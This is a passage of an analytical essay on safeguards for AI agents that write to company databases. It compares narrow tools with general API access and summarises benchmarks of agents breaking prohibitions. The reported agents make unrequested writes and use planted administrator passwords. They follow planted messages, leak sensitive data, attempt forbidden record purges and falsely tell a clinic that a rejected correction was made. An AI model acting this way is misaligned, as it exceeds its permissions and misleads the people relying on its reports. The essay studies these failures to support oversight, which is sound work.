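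The rest of the batch needs different repairs. Someone has to correct the 15 wrong amounts, cancel the 10 rows without an invoice and enter the 30 missing invoices, which no backup contains.

The cost of all this depends largely on how soon someone notices. Suppose four of the 80 repeats fall due each working day, reclaiming a payment takes an hour of work, and the agent goes on adding about 1,000 rows a day:

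| Working days until discovery | Repeats already paid | Hours to reclaim payments | Later rows a full restore would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20,000 |

Every line of the table has the same number of faulty rows, but after 20 days the company can no longer fix any of the repeats inside its own database. A 48-hour undo period does not help if the company first learns of the repeats from a supplier's monthly statement.

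A company can also gain time by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If it had held every payment until the fourth working day after entry, it would have discovered the 12 duplicates before paying any of them, but it would have paid some urgent invoices a few days late.

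## Two disputes about tools and models

Every control takes work to build and maintain, and people who deploy agents disagree about how many they need. Some argue that an agent with a properly restricted account doesn't also need narrow, purpose-built tools. Others expect models to improve so much that most controls will become unnecessary.

### Narrow tools or general access

A narrow tool performs one operation with a fixed set of inputs. For example, a tool called "create incident" might accept only a title, a description and a priority. With general access, the agent can send any request the application's API accepts, and only the account's permissions limit what it can do.

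*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* makes the case for general access. Its researchers, most of them at ServiceNow, first published it in April 2026 and later revised it. They set agents 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab (which hosts software projects) and ERPNext (which handles accounts, stock and orders). Some agents had ready-made collections of tools, some worked through a browser, and some had a terminal, where they could write and run any command. The researchers also tested an agent with a single general tool that could send any request to the API. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

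| Interface | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| One general API tool | 72.6% | 80.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | $0.15 |

Missing tools explain part of the gap. The ServiceNow collection had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that none of them offered, such as ordering a laptop from the company's catalogue. On the 444 tasks that were feasible with every interface, agents scored 51.6% with narrow tools and 72.7% with the terminal. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to rigid inputs. A tool for creating incidents may accept a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens, so an agent using it can't fill in the others. The ERPNext collection had only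 seven tools, but they worked on any type of record, and agents with ready-made tools came closest to matching the terminal's results there.

These results are strong evidence against using ready-made collections of narrow tools for varied work, but weaker evidence against tools that a company builds for one job. The invoice agent, for example, only has to look up suppliers and enter invoices, which two or three well-designed tools would cover.

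The general API tool did about as well as the terminal, so most of the advantage comes from flexible requests rather than the terminal itself. In a terminal, an agent can write a loop that updates hundreds of records with one command, whereas with the general tool, the model must decide on each request separately. The researchers count such loops as an advantage because they save time and money, but a loop can also repeat one mistake across hundreds of records.

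### Control at the credential

The researchers argue that a company should control the agent through its credential, the password or token that identifies its account. Restrictions on the account limit the agent whatever command it uses. In their analysis of Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, 97.3% of the terminal agent's commands were ordinary API requests. A list of permitted commands would therefore achieve little, because the one command the agent needs gives it access to the whole API.

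*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* recommends giving the agent an account with a narrow role, making access read-only for tasks that only retrieve information, and having the platform log activity. It also suggests isolating the agent so that it can connect only to that platform, and having a proxy add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. The proxy can also log or refuse individual requests. The researchers' test setup did not include such a proxy, and they state that their results don't establish that terminal agents are ready for unsupervised work in production.

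They grant that narrow tools have advantages. Fixed fields restrict what the agent can enter, and the company can grant or withhold each tool. The log is also easier to read, because nobody has to work out what a shell command did. But these advantages last only as long as the tools cover the work. When the tools did not cover a task, agents sometimes made changes in a form harder to audit than a direct request.

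The argument for the credential is convincing for operations the agent should never perform, such as deleting invoices, but much less so for duplicates, which a restricted account can still create. A narrow tool can accept one invoice at a time and attach the idempotency key itself. A proxy could do the same for general requests, but somebody would have to write a rule for each type of request, which is much the same work as building the tools.

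### An audit of unrequested changes

The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* would miss a duplicate, so the researchers also audited every request to change data in 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 runs with narrow tools. The runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Finding | Terminal | Narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one attempted write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
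| Attempted writes per run | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Attempts that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Second record created when the task asked for one | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Write attempted when the task only asked for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

The comparison of duplicates is misleading, although narrow tools look safer there and on every other line. The 200 runs come from 50 form-filling tasks, each run with all four models. Agents with narrow tools completed only 2% of these tasks, compared with 89% for agents with the terminal. For two of the five types of form, the narrow collection had no suitable tool, so agents couldn't create a first record, let alone a duplicate. One of the terminal's two duplicates was on one of these forms.

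Two cases are also too few to estimate the rate reliably. They are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or between one and 36 extra rows on a day with 1,000 invoices. The audit reports totals for each interface but not for each model, so it doesn't show whether one model made both duplicates.

The tasks that required only reading data allow a fairer comparison, because any write in them is unrequested. The terminal agents attempted a write in 1.9% of these runs, and the agents with narrow tools did so in 0.4%. If the two interfaces carried the same risk, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. In one task, the agent only had to read the access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one.

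Most of the terminal's extra writes were retries. The terminal agent sent two or more writes to the same address in 61.8% of runs, compared with 20.2% for narrow tools. Retrying after a clear refusal is harmless, but retrying when the network loses a reply could create duplicates, which the audit did not test. The audit also examined only requests and replies, not the final state of the data, so it could miss records that business rules created afterwards.

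Researchers could settle the dispute by giving one model the same tasks through a terminal, a general API tool and narrow tools that cover all the work. They would test each interface with a full account and with a restricted one. The tasks should include batches of several hundred records and some lost replies. Researchers would then compare the database before and after each run to count the unrequested rows per 1,000 writes, and could report that rate next to the share of tasks completed.

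Reliably telling whether duplicates occur in 1% of runs or 0.5% would take about 4,700 runs per interface, far more than the audit had. At the study's average cost per run with Sonnet 4.6, that would be roughly $2,600 for the terminal and $2,400 for narrow tools, though large batches would cost more.

Until someone runs such a test, narrow tools seem better for an agent that does one job thousands of times, and general access seems better for an agent whose tasks change daily, though both agents need a restricted account.

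### Better models and the damage they do

Better models make fewer errors of some kinds, such as the duplicates after missing confirmations in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. They can also be more consistent. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* tested ten versions of each type of ServiceNow task, with different records and values. With a terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79%. But Sonnet got all ten versions right for only 9% of task types, compared with 41% for Opus. If models keep improving this way, a company might reasonably wait for a better one instead of building more controls.

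*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* shows that the choice of model can matter even among small models. In its October 2026 trials with default accounts, the four main models caused permanent loss in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. Counting only original records, the range was 1.5% to 8.1%. The differences between models were about as large as those between database systems.

The researchers also tested models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, but found no clear effect of size on safety. This evidence is weak because they ran each of these tasks with only one random seed, and the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. They cite a similar result from SABER, a test of coding agents in which harmful actions were about as common with 397 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

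The models also differed in how often they used a password they weren't supposed to use. Under least privilege, Qwen3.5-9B used a planted administrator password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw one, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Kaya and colleagues stress that they did not design the study to rank models. The models they tested are also far from the frontier, so the study leaves the question open for the models that companies are most likely to buy.

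### Frontier models and forbidden changes

Banerjee and colleagues published results for sixteen systems on 22 October 2026. Their 555 simulated customer-management tasks include 165 with at least one prohibition: an action the agent must not attempt, an identifier it must not use, or a record that must stay unchanged. Across all systems, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs on these tasks.

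Claude Opus 5 avoided violations in 154 of the 165 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the best overall score, in 152. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, did so in 153. The two weakest systems, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, did so in 140 each. Switching from either of them to Opus 5 would cut violations from 25 to 11, but switching from Haiku 4.5 would cut them only from 12 to 11.

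Nemotron Super 3 120B was the most compliant system, with 157, but it ranked only 14th overall and made the fewest tool calls per task. An agent that does less has fewer chances to break rules, so a low violation rate is meaningful only alongside the amount of work completed.

Only 45 of the 165 tasks protect particular records, and the compliance figures combine these with the other prohibitions. The checks also cover only the records the designers listed, so an unexpected row elsewhere could go unnoticed. The benchmark is good evidence that frontier models still break explicit rules, but it doesn't measure how many extra rows they create.

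*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 22 and 23 October 2026. Era is a product that simulates a company's business software and fills it with invented data. Most of the 41 tasks are ordinary requests with a trap, such as a misleading message or a change that the system refuses. The agents could attempt any change, but a gateway blocked and recorded every attempt. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one.

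The researchers ran 19 models three times on every task. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. These are the results for the four models with the fewest violations and three others:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Runs that did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 81 of 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 88 of 123 |
| Nova Pro | 23% | 30 of 122 |
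| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 78 of 123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 71 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 49 of 121 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 45 of 122 |

Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5, but newer models weren't always better. Sonnet 5 had a slightly higher violation rate than the older Sonnet 4.5, which had 48%. The rate for OpenAI's Sol models fell from 51% for GPT-5.6 to 29% for GPT-6.1, but only GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference. Like Nemotron Super, Nova Pro had few violations but did little correct work.

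Few violations were attempts to make a forbidden change. Agents made false claims in 290 runs, followed planted text in 266 and sent sensitive data to the wrong people in 249, but they acted against a stated policy in only 13, or 0.6%. The 0.6% figure understates the risk because few tasks invited such an action. Nearly all 13 involved attempts to purge records that the company had to keep, and they came from a single task in which a senior-sounding user asked for the purge. The models ran that task 57 times, and roughly one run in five ended in an attempt.

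The other violations can also lead to bad records. In one task, planted Slack messages contradicted the official status of a support ticket, and agents reported the false status in 47 of 57 runs. An agent that copied this status into another table would create a wrong record. In another task, the system rejected a correction to a patient's allergy information, but agents told the clinic in 10 of 57 runs that the record was up to date. This adds no wrong row to the database, but the correction is missing and the clinic believes it was made.

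Sadon and colleagues chose tasks likely to induce mistakes, so the 22% rate for the best models is not an estimate of how often they fail in ordinary work. The rate also depends on the grading rules. After seeing early results, the researchers added rules that raised Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. The gateway blocked every write, so the benchmark measures what agents attempted, not how many bad rows a real system would have contained.

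### Fewer errors, more bad records

Even a large improvement in models can leave a company with more bad records, because the number also depends on how much the agents write:

bad records = records written × error rate

The invoice agent gets about 1.5% of its amounts wrong, or 15 a day on 1,000 invoices. A model with a fifth of that error rate would get three a day wrong. But the company might then trust agents with orders, expenses and stock as well. If they write 10,000 records a day at the new rate of 0.3%, 30 records are wrong, twice as many as before. The errors are also harder to find, because a reviewer has to check about 1,000 records instead of 200 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

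For runaway loops, the limit on each run can matter more than the model. Take the company with 2,000 agent runs a day, two of them bad, and assume for simplicity that each bad run is a loop that writes 40,000 surplus rows unless a write cap stops it at 1,500:

| Model | Bad runs per day | Surplus rows per day without a cap | Surplus rows per day with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 80,000 | 3,000 |
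| Ten times as reliable | 0.2 | 8,000 | 300 |

The current model with a cap creates fewer surplus rows than the better model without one. Keeping the cap also has little downside, since it rarely affects a normal run.

Better models do weaken the case for controls that interrupt people. With the better model, this company's monitor would still raise about 20 false alarms a day, but real alarms would fall from almost two a day to about one every five or six days. About one alarm in 110 would then be real, down from one in twelve. A company could reasonably relax such a monitor, or require approval for fewer runs, while keeping its caps and unique keys.

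Researchers could test which controls a better model makes unnecessary by running several generations of models on the same tasks and switching off one control at a time. If the newest model produces no more unrequested rows per 1,000 writes without a control than with it, that control may no longer be necessary. The tasks would have to include late requests and business rules that the agent can't see, since better reasoning helps little with either.

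This is expensive to prove because the failures are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 goes wrong, researchers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. GPT-6 Astra's 123 runs in the Era benchmark cost $125, so 30,000 similar runs would cost about $30,000. Researchers could start more cheaply by adding a count of surplus rows to the programs that Kaya and colleagues published, then using them to test the newest models.
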